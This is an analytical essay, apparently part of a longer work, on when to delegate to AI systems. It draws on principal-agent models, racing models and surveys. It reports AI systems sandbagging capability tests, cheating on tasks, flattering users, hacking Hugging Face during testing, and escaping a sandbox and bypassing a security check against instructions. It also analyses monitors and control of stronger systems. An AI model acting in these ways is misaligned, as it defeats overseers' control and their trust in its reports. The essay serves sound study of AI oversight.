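Alice knows which decision she is delegating. Herrmann and colleagues show that the requirements are much stricter if she wants to be better off delegating every decision that could arise.

Kevin Dorst and his co-authors proved in 2021 that even if the agent shares the principal's aims, she has to trust his estimates completely. If she learns that he expects something to be worth at least 10, she must expect that too. If his aims may differ from hers, she also has to agree with how he ranks the options. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning what he believes and wants, he must prefer it too.

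The proof shows that for any disagreement, there is a decision the prime minister should not delegate. Suppose the former central banker agrees with her about everything, except that he would protect bondholders before pensioners in a recession. We can then construct a decision that forces a choice between the two groups if a recession comes and makes no difference otherwise. She would do worse by letting him make it. Because the test covers every possible decision, a single disagreement is enough to fail it.

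The test ignores how much the disagreement matters. An expert who wanted to borrow just 0.1 billion too much would fail it, because he would choose wrongly between the right figure and one 0.1 billion too high, even though the prime minister would hardly notice the difference. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument against giving an agent broad authority than it first appears. In practice, she needs an agent who does better than she would, on average, over the decisions likely to come up. The stricter test becomes more relevant if a rival or the agent himself can influence which decisions those are.

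A principal can tolerate more disagreement when she knows the agent will face only one kind of decision. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice will be offered a bet that costs her *x* if it stays dry and pays her 1 − *x* if it rains. She doesn't yet know *x*, and she thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, but she believes that his estimates are far too timid, and that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%.

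If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, he takes the bet only when it is going to rain. Otherwise he does what she would have done without him. She therefore never loses by delegating, and if *x* is 0.5 she gains 0.25 on average. They still disagree about some bets, though. If *x* is 0.9 and he says 60%, he turns down a bet that she would be certain of winning once she knew his forecast. Without the forecast she would have turned it down too, so this doesn't count against delegating. She could do better by asking for his forecast and placing the bets herself, because he wants the same things and has no reason to mislead her.

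### Options the principal does not have

An agent with greater reach can be worth having even if he makes decisions no better than the principal does. Suppose Alice is equally likely to meet any of three kinds of box, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She opens the first kind, is indifferent to opening the second and leaves the third closed, so she averages 0.67 per box. An agent with the same beliefs also meets two kinds that she can't reach, worth 2.5 and 5. If all five kinds are equally likely, he averages 1.90. He could keep up to 1.23 per box for himself before she would be better off without him.

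Herrmann and colleagues note that it can make sense to delegate even to an agent who is trying to harm the principal. If the best she can do alone is worth 3 to her and the agent's options are worth between 4 and 10 to her, the worst he can do is give her 4.

But greater reach can also add terrible options. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of picking the option worth 10 and a 1% chance of being hostile and picking the worst one available. If the worst one is worth −1,000 to her, her expected payoff falls to −0.1, and she should settle for 3. At these odds, she should delegate only if the worst option is worth more than −690.

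She can't do this calculation if she doesn't know the ruinous option exists, and asking the agent what he can do may not reveal it. *Iterated Revelation*, a study of how to get experts to reveal actions the decision maker hasn't thought of, finds that a decision maker who can't make credible commitments can't ensure full disclosure. An agent may reasonably fear that she will forbid whatever he reveals, or do it without him.

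A principal can also limit how many cases the agent affects. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who gives an AI some facts about patients and asks it who needs a risky treatment. The AI's goal is either to help or to do harm. Each correct treatment counts as 1 and each mistaken one as −1.

Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, which is worth 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead claim that two thirds of the larger group need it. This fits the known total of 40%, so nobody can detect the lie, and the doctors treat 60% of patients for no benefit. If these were the only two possibilities, the doctors should use the AI only if it had more than a 60% chance of wanting to help.

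If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives a fact that singles out 1% of them, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated by mistake. The possible benefit shrinks in the same proportion, so the limit doesn't make a bad bet worth taking. It mainly helps a principal who could not tolerate the worst outcome.

### Abilities that a system can hide

A principal can test an AI system before deciding how much power to give it. The system can fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out what a principal can learn under these conditions.

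Their first example is much like the prime minister's borrowing problem, with an AI system in place of the expert and figures again on a scale from 0 to 1. The system has a bias of *b* and can set any figure up to its capability *c*. The principal announces in advance what ceiling she will put on the figure for each test score. If she knew the bias, her best ceiling would be 1 − *b*, as with the biased finance expert, or *c* if that is lower.

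Suppose the principal is equally likely to have either of two systems. The less able one can set figures up to 0.9 and the abler one up to 1. The best ceiling is 0.9 for one system, which has a bias of 0.1, and 0.6 for the other, which has a bias of 0.4.

If the abler system has the smaller bias, the test works perfectly. The abler system passes because passing earns it the higher ceiling. The less able system would also prefer that ceiling, but it can't pass.

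If the more capable system has the larger bias, it fails the test on purpose to get the ceiling meant for the other system. The principal then does best to ignore the test and set the same ceiling of about 0.71 for both.

| The principal's expected loss | Abler system has the smaller bias | Abler system has the larger bias |
|---|---|---|
| She knows which system she has | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| She uses the test and allows for sandbagging | 0.042 | 0.047 |
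| She sets one ceiling for both | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| She takes the test at face value | 0.042 | 0.055 |

In this example, she loses more by believing the test than by being unable to use it, but all of these losses are smaller than the 0.083 she could expect to lose if she chose the figure herself.

Tests let the principal do as well as with full knowledge exactly when the best ceiling, the lower of *c* and 1 − *b*, never falls as capability rises. If bias never falls as capability rises, the principal does no better with tests than with a single ceiling for all systems. Tests can also help without matching full knowledge. Suppose the least capable of three equally likely systems has a bias of 0.1, the middle one 0.4 and the most capable 0.2. The principal should give the first two the same ceiling of 0.71 and raise it to 0.8 for a system that proves it is the most capable.

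Bergemann and colleagues assume that the principal can commit herself to these ceilings, but in the two-system example she wouldn't need to. If the abler system is less biased, she doesn't want to change its ceiling after it passes. If it is more biased, it fails on purpose, she learns nothing, and she chooses 0.71 anyway. She does still have to leave the system's figure unchanged afterwards, as with the finance expert.

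Leading AI companies have policies that require stricter safeguards for models that score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities. Such a policy can reward a model for scoring badly, and Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. The policies can still make sense, because a more capable system may be able to do more damage, whereas in the example a given error does the same harm whichever system makes it. But developers who tighten limits as scores rise need some other evidence that a low score is genuine.

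### When the bias is unknown

In their second example, every system can do anything, and the principal is unsure only about its bias. Asking it doesn't help. A more biased system wants a higher ceiling, while she wants to give it a lower one, so it would claim whatever bias earned the most freedom. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single ceiling does at least as well as any menu of permissions, as long as no possible bias exceeds that ceiling. The best one is

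1 − √(mean bias² + variance of bias)

The two terms under the root also make up the loss from an expert's bias in the squared-loss formula. A smaller mean bias and a smaller variance are perfect substitutes when choosing the ceiling.

They are complements in value, however, meaning that improving one makes improving the other worth more. Suppose half of the systems a training method might produce have a bias 0.2 above the mean and half have a bias 0.2 below it.

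| Mean bias | Loss if the bias varies and she doesn't know it | Loss if every system has the mean bias | Loss if the bias varies but she learns it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0568 | 0.0540 | 0.0460 |
| 0.2 | 0.0436 | 0.0293 | 0.0373 |

Removing the variation saves her about 0.014 when the mean bias is 0.2, but only about 0.003 when it is 0.3. With the higher mean she keeps the ceiling low, which already stops the worst systems from doing much harm. She gives better aligned systems more freedom, so being able to predict how they will use it matters more.

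Bergemann and colleagues call low variance "interpretability" and include research that examines the inside of a model. That research may be closer to the last column, in which the systems still vary but the principal learns which one she has and sets the ceiling accordingly. This knowledge is worth about 0.011 to her when the mean bias is 0.3 and 0.006 when it is 0.2. So the complementarity holds for training methods that give more predictable results, but in this example it reverses for tools that reveal the bias of a finished system, which are more useful to a developer whose systems are poorly aligned.

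### Using one system to control another

A principal who can't tell how biased an AI system is might use another AI to find out. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can't do the work itself but can see the stronger system's bias. The monitor has its own bias and will act on it with whatever power it gets. In their numerical example, the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong system's is either 0.3 or zero.

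| Chance that the strong system is biased | Monitor can only approve or refuse it | Monitor can limit its actions | Monitor can set its rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

The principal should give the monitor more power as the strong system becomes less trustworthy. A monitor with full control over rewards replaces the strong system's bias with its own, which benefits the principal only if the strong system is likely enough to be biased.

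In theory, the principal can do better with a menu of rewards that makes the monitor report honestly. If the monitor misreports the bias, the rewards sometimes lead the strong system to take an extreme action that the monitor would hate. But an honest mistake has the same effect. If the extreme action is 1.6 and the monitor understates the bias by 0.05, the principal's loss is about 0.022, more than twice what it would be if the monitor set the rewards freely.

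A principal can also reduce two systems' errors by basing their rewards on the gap between their actions. Suppose one system has a bias of 0.2 and the other −0.2, and the principal knows only that the biases are opposite. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that can reduce both errors to 0.02, because the size of the gap reveals the biases. Two copies of the same model would have no gap between their actions, so these rewards would not reduce their shared bias.

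### Systems without consistent aims

Both frameworks treat the agent as if it were maximizing something. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this describes real models' mistakes. The researchers gave models the same task many times and split their errors into bias (the same mistake each time) and variance (answers that differ).

As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their errors. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy.

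A principal can often reduce random error by running the system several times. If the system's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 8, averaging four independent answers cuts the expected loss from 9 to 3. She can't do this with an action she can take only once.

These results don't settle whether more capable systems have worse aims. The models date from 2025, and a model's consistent wrong answers may come from missing knowledge rather than bad aims. A high share of random errors also doesn't rule out a rare, deliberate betrayal, which would barely affect an average over ordinary tasks.

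### Decisions that happen only once

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by trying both options repeatedly, but they warn that this works less well as the stakes rise. Learning this way can be slow even when the stakes are low. Alice would need to try about 26,000 boxes each way to distinguish a difference as small as that between 2.00 and 1.92 from chance at the usual 95% confidence level.

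An agent has the least reason to protect its reputation when making the last decision in a series. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user decides whether to delegate tasks to an AI that reports how confident it is. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the final round. The user may still delegate if the AI's reputation is good enough, but can't assume that its stated confidence is honest.

A principal facing something new may not know how likely different situations are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such a principal when she wants to minimize her worst possible loss. If she has to use a fixed rule, she should give the agent full discretion when his bias is at most 0.5, and otherwise set the figure at 0.5 herself. This threshold is higher than Dessein's 0.289 because she compares the agent's bias with her own worst mistake instead of her average one.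 If she knows only an upper limit on the bias, she should plan as if the bias equals that limit.

A principal who is cautious about circumstances can therefore have reason to delegate, but caution about the agent is a reason to keep control. The threshold that He and colleagues find, like Dessein's, does not protect against a system that might do something ruinous.

### Harm to other people

Both frameworks evaluate an agent by what happens to the principal. Suppose people outside the deal lose a total of 2 each time Alice's box is opened.

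| Who decides | Alice's average payoff | Outsiders' average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Adviser who shares her aims | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Adviser who values opening 3 less | 1.83 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The reluctant adviser is now the best of the three for everyone taken together, even though he is misaligned with Alice. But she has no reason to choose him as long as other people bear the damage. If the law made her pay for it, he would be a better choice for her than the loyal adviser.

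## Whether customers will buy abler models they trust less

A company that uses an AI system has much the same incentives as Alice. The company can work out how much the system would add to its own profits, and it may have little reason to consider the harm to anyone else.

Many customers will probably buy the most capable model they can get, even if they doubt its aims. This prediction rests on four premises. The most capable model on sale is sometimes not the one people trust most. Customers can see what a model can do more easily than what it is aiming for. They keep the gains from using the most capable model and bear only part of the harm if it betrays them. They lose business by holding back if their competitors use it.

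### The ablest model and the most trusted one

Customers would not have to choose between ability and trustworthiness if the most capable model were always the most trustworthy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two large commercial models kept their users' secrets better than the small models did before the small ones received special training. Some design choices also improve both qualities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of having models write out their reasoning before answering, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. But it also says other safety measures are likely to make models slower, more expensive or worse at reasoning.

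Highly capable systems have also given people reasons to distrust them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was a reason to trust OpenAI's agents less, though not to think them less capable.

Which model a customer trusts also depends on what the customer wants it to do. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and these limits made the Pentagon distrust Claude. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. Another customer could trust Claude more because of those limits.

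Here a customer gave up a capable model over objections to the supplier's rules, which seems to contradict the argument. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, so the Pentagon may not have expected to lose much capability. Trump also allowed six months for the change, presumably because some agencies could not replace Claude right away. And the Pentagon was objecting to limits that Anthropic had stated openly, so the case is weak evidence of how customers respond to hidden aims.

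Some Western companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, despite official warnings about security. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. A few weeks later, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

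The American tests covered DeepSeek, not Qwen, so they don't show that Airbnb accepted this weakness. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can also keep its data away from the developer. Price seems to matter at least as much as ability in these cases. The cases show that doubts about a model's origin don't always prevent a purchase, but not that customers will give up trust to get a more capable model.

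### What customers can see

A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code. It takes much longer to find out whether the model would ever act against her, because a model that would do so only rarely can still behave well for a long time.

A customer may also mistake agreement for loyalty, as a director can with a yes-man. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people trusted flattering models more and preferred them, even though the flattery made them more convinced they were right and less willing to settle a quarrel.

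*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a different preference in an experiment with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants completed a questionnaire that measured their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation, and saw replies from three AI advisers. One recommended the decision that matched the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision.

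When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%. They may have wanted to hear an alternative that still took their values seriously.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the research on flattery. Park and colleagues inferred which decision each participant favoured from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who valued friendship above achievement might still have planned to stay at home and work, so an adviser counted as disagreeing with her would actually have agreed. Participants also saw the three replies side by side, whereas most people who ask an AI system for advice see only one.

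### Who pays for a betrayal

Suppose an AI agent, like the expert in the earlier betrayal example, adds 10 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of betrayal. A betrayal would cause a total loss of 5,000, but the company using the agent would bear only 500 of it. The rest would fall on others, such as customers whose private records the agent might leak. On average, the company gains 5 a year by using the agent, while everyone taken together loses 40.

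| Yearly chance of betrayal | Company's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | What the company does | Is it worth it for everyone together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 | Uses the agent | Yes |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | Uses the agent | No |
| 3% | 15 | 150 | Refuses it | No |

The company and the public disagree when the chance of betrayal is between 0.2% and 2%. Below that range, the agent is safe enough for both, and above it the company refuses the agent out of self-interest.

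The company also has too little reason to check the agent's work. Suppose an inspector would charge 8 a year and cut the chance of betrayal from 1% to 0.5%. He would save the company only 2.5, so it wouldn't hire him, even though he would save everyone combined 25.

Many developers do skip checks. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar has an interest in reporting that developers check too little. Some developers may also have skipped the check because a mistake would have done little harm or a colleague would review the code later.

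Courts could narrow the gap by making the company pay for more of the damage. At a 1% chance of betrayal, the company would refuse the agent if it had to pay more than 1,000 of the 5,000 in damage. This remedy fails if the company is too small to pay. A company with assets of 800 can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most 8 and it would still use the agent.

The law could instead make the supplier pay the remaining 4,500. The supplier would then have to charge 45 more a year to cover the risk, and the company would reject the agent unless the supplier found a cheap way to make it safer.

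The weakest assumption in this premise is that customers keep all the gains. Suppose the agent creates 60 a year in value, but competition forces the company to pass on 50 of it as lower prices. The company's own calculation is unchanged, but everyone together now gains 10 after subtracting the expected harm of 50. If a court made the company pay for all the damage, the company would refuse an agent that was worth using. Whether customers buy too much risky AI therefore depends on how much of the benefit, as well as the harm, goes to other people.

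### When competitors use it

A company that waits for a more trustworthy model may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Much of the same reasoning applies to companies that compete by using AI.

Each of *n* rivals has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A low *s* would mean that a customer uses a faster or more capable model that the customer trusts less. The rival whose ability minus *s* is highest wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s*. If it succeeds, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a rival minds somebody else winning. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone gets 0.

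Suppose that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, and that all the rivals start with the same *s*. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops reducing its safety when the gain equals the loss:

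s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, including two cases in which the rivals know more.

| Rivals and enmity | Nobody knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rivals, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 rivals, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 rivals, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
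| 5 rivals, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity both increase the danger here. Information does too, because a rival that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader takes more when it sees another rival close behind. Risk falls when ability matters more. For example, if μ were 2, two rivals with no information would choose complete safety even at the highest enmity.

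One of the model's assumptions fits ordinary customers less well. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster hurts all the rivals equally, but if a bank's AI agent emptied the bank's accounts, other banks might lose little. Suppose instead that losers get 1 − *e* whether or not the winner has a disaster. With five rivals, no information and an enmity of 0.5, each then chooses a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. Rivals choose more safety because losing is now worth a certain 0.5, up from an average of 0.2 when losers also suffered from the winner's disasters.

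Shared harm can thus make restraint less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players may race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Suppose that using a new system first is worth 100 to a company and using it second is worth 20. If the company's rival will use it anyway, and this already creates a 1% risk of a catastrophe for both, the company faces that risk whatever it does, so it compares only 100 with 20. But if joining in would raise the risk to 1.1%, a company that would lose more than 80,000 in a catastrophe should wait.

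Some models of this kind predict racing only at some levels of danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms race endlessly when the risk is low but not when it is high, though restraint is harder to maintain if they can hide their capabilities.

How much an abler model helps a customer compete also matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is about states that compete over a dangerous military technology and must balance its safety against its performance. These races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. By the same reasoning, a trading firm that profits only by being faster than everyone else should feel more pressure to use a risky model than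 a dentist whose patients rarely compare practices.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to this pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. Real companies have more at stake, but they also have lawyers and regulators, and a reputation to protect.

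Individual workers can feel the same pressure. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes Marc Backes, a software engineer who finds coding with AI less fulfilling. No manager is pushing him to use it, but he uses it because he expects to be left behind otherwise.

He may be right, but competitors who use AI do not always gain much. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) describes three company trials covering 4,867 developers, in which those who used an AI coding tool completed about 26% more tasks a week. It also describes a study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that found the opposite among 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well. Both results involve older tools, so they are weak evidence of how large the advantage is now. But a company may take risks even if it faces no real disadvantage, because,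 as Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, overestimating a rival can lead a competitor to invest too much in capability and too little in safety.

Making AI safer does not always relieve the pressure either. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether advances in safety research would always make AI systems safer. Such advances might not if people respond to a safer system by giving it more to do. Suppose a company gains 10*p* from handing a share *p* of its decisions to an agent. The chance of a disaster is *rp*², where a lower *r* means a safer agent, and a disaster would cost the company 100. The company's expected net gain is highest when *p* is 0.05/*r*. If *r* is 0.1, it hands over half its decisions and has a 2.5% chance of disaster. If a safety breakthrough halves *r*, it hands over all of them, and the chance of disaster rises to 5%. The company is still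 better off, but anyone else the disaster would hurt is worse off.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that lowering the price of AI developers' inputs can make competition safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power.

### Using AI without trusting it

Surveys of software developers show that many use AI without fully trusting it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43% to 33% over the same period.

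Libnanews reports that in the 2026 survey, about 66% of the developers who answered the question on use said they used coding assistants or agents. Almost half trusted AI when they could easily check its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. These developers volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical.

The surveys only weakly support the argument about customers. Their questions about trust are mostly about whether the output is right, which is a matter of competence. A developer who doubts that an AI tool has written correct code doesn't necessarily suspect it of working for someone else. And a developer who checks every line is treating the tool as an adviser, so she doesn't need to trust it much.

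The trend in trust is also hard to interpret. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted the latest trends in AI* (2026) notes that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience may make people trust the tools more, or people who already trust them may use them more often.

Some companies already let agents do much more than advise. Uber says it assigns more than 70% of its requests for code changes to agents, Libnanews reports, although engineers still review some of the work. The requests vary in size, so this doesn't mean agents do 70% of the work.

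In the second part of their experiment, Park and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the same advisers for new tasks. In six tasks, which included apologizing to someone, giving money to charity and screening job candidates, participants could consult an adviser or let it act for them. In a separate set of tasks, they could let an adviser draft a reply to a friend. In every task, they could turn down all three advisers.

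| What the adviser would do | Participants refused all three |
|---|---|
| Give advice | 12% |
| Draft a message for review | 27% |
| Act for the participant | 38% |

The tasks were the same for advice and action, so they cannot explain the increase from 12% to 38%. Participants who ranked one value well above its rival were also less willing to let an adviser draft a message. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

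Even so, participants let an AI system act for them in 62% of cases. When they did, they showed no clear preference for the adviser that had shared both their decisions and their reasons. They may have had too little information to choose between the advisers, because they had seen each one answer only eight dilemmas and could not see what it would do in the new tasks. The result therefore may not mean that people care little about an agent's values once they have decided to delegate.

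The experiment shows that people are more cautious about delegating than about taking advice. But its tasks were hypothetical, and because it did not vary competence, it does not show how able an agent would have to be for people to delegate to it despite distrusting its values.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also left this question open. They asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate AI systems. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them through unfamiliar reasoning, and one reasoned as a thoughtful person would. Most participants preferred the last system in 5 of 16 areas, including bail decisions and military targeting. They were least likely to prefer one system over the others for forecasting weather and scheduling meetings.

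When the researchers asked about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, most participants called accuracy essential. A little over a quarter said it was essential that a system decide as they would if they had enough time and information. Keswani and colleagues accept that a dramatic difference in accuracy could be enough reason to choose the more accurate system. A better test would ask people to choose between a system that reasons as they do and one that reasons in a less familiar way but makes, say, half as many mistakes.

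### Disloyalty as a defect

Customers may be able to avoid a disloyal model without knowing anything about its aims. If an agent fakes its results, the customer hasn't received the work she paid for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes this point briefly, saying that safety is an aspect of performance because nobody wants an unsafe agent.

METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how closely ability and trust can be linked. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not treat these figures as robust measurements. Still, a customer who wanted honest work would find Sol much less capable than the higher figure suggests, because it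 could handle tasks of only a day or two rather than nearly seven working weeks.

Customers can punish this kind of defect if they notice it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers who skip safety precautions work faster, but nobody adopts their products if they are exposed. Suppose two developers share a market in proportion to their speed. If one skips precautions and works 1.5 times as fast, its share rises from 50% to 60%. But if the chance of exposure is above one in six, its average share falls below 50%, and it would do better to take the precautions.

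Developers can also change tools quickly. @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026) reports JetBrains survey figures on the tools professional developers use at work. The share using Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May to July. The share using GitHub Copilot, the earlier leader, fell from 29% to 21% in a year. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reports that respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about equally, but 49% wanted to use Anthropic's the following year, compared with 32% for OpenAI's. These figures don't show whether people wanted to switch because of trust, ability or price.

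OpenAI's sales apparently grew fast after the attack on Hugging Face. The Business Times reported on August 13 that the company's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, and Axios reported on September 29 that it was near $70 billion. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two reports may have measured revenue differently. If the figures are roughly right, customers did not leave in large numbers. The figures don't show why customers bought, or whether sales would have grown faster without the attack. The agents had attacked an outside company during a test, so customers may have seen little risk to themselves.

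Customers can turn against a flaw that they liked at first, as they did with flattery. Early tests of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model suggested that users liked it, but OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 after users complained that it praised them for almost anything. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users asked for the older model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Some of these users may have missed its warmth or style more than its flattery, but they evidently did not consider its tendency to agree with them a reason to leave.

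Rare defects are much less likely than common ones to affect sales. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and the customer checks 10 of them at random. If it has faked 30, she has about a 98% chance of finding at least one fake. If it has faked only one, her chance is 10%, and that one may be the job where faking does the most damage.

A supplier might also respond to complaints by training the model until customers stop catching it cheating. This could make the model honest or only better at hiding its cheating, and the supplier couldn't tell which from the fall in complaints.

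## Whether developers hold back able models they do not trust

A developer is the first principal to decide how far to trust a new model, because its own staff use the model for research and programming before release. It can stop using the model, restrict what the model may do, sell only some of its functions, or not sell it at all. OpenAI did each of these at least once between the spring and autumn of 2026, although most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

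### A long-running research model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead. Its closed environment blocked it from posting there. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then published the method.

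This looks more like a mistake about whose instructions took priority than betrayal. OpenAI still lost control of a valuable result. Other contestants used the method, and several later records cite it, including one set by a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it got around a security check that had stopped it. Unlike a vizier planning treason, it openly told the user what it was doing, but this protected OpenAI only if somebody was reading its messages.

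OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it for the user to review. When OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since.

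The rerun is weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform in new situations, because OpenAI had designed them with these incidents in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named, played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the same model. Either OpenAI restored access to the first model too early, or it had to withdraw two models from internal use within a few months.

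A developer may also keep using a model it knows to be misaligned. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a reader who, in their own words rather than OpenAI's, interprets the company's stated policy as reserving the right to do this internally, under restrictions, to get useful safety research from such models. The policy would make sense if the restrictions worked. It is the same choice as appointing an expert but capping how much they can borrow and having an independent auditor check their work.

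### Restricting the most trusted model

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

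OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on September 1. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later but at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the phased release with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

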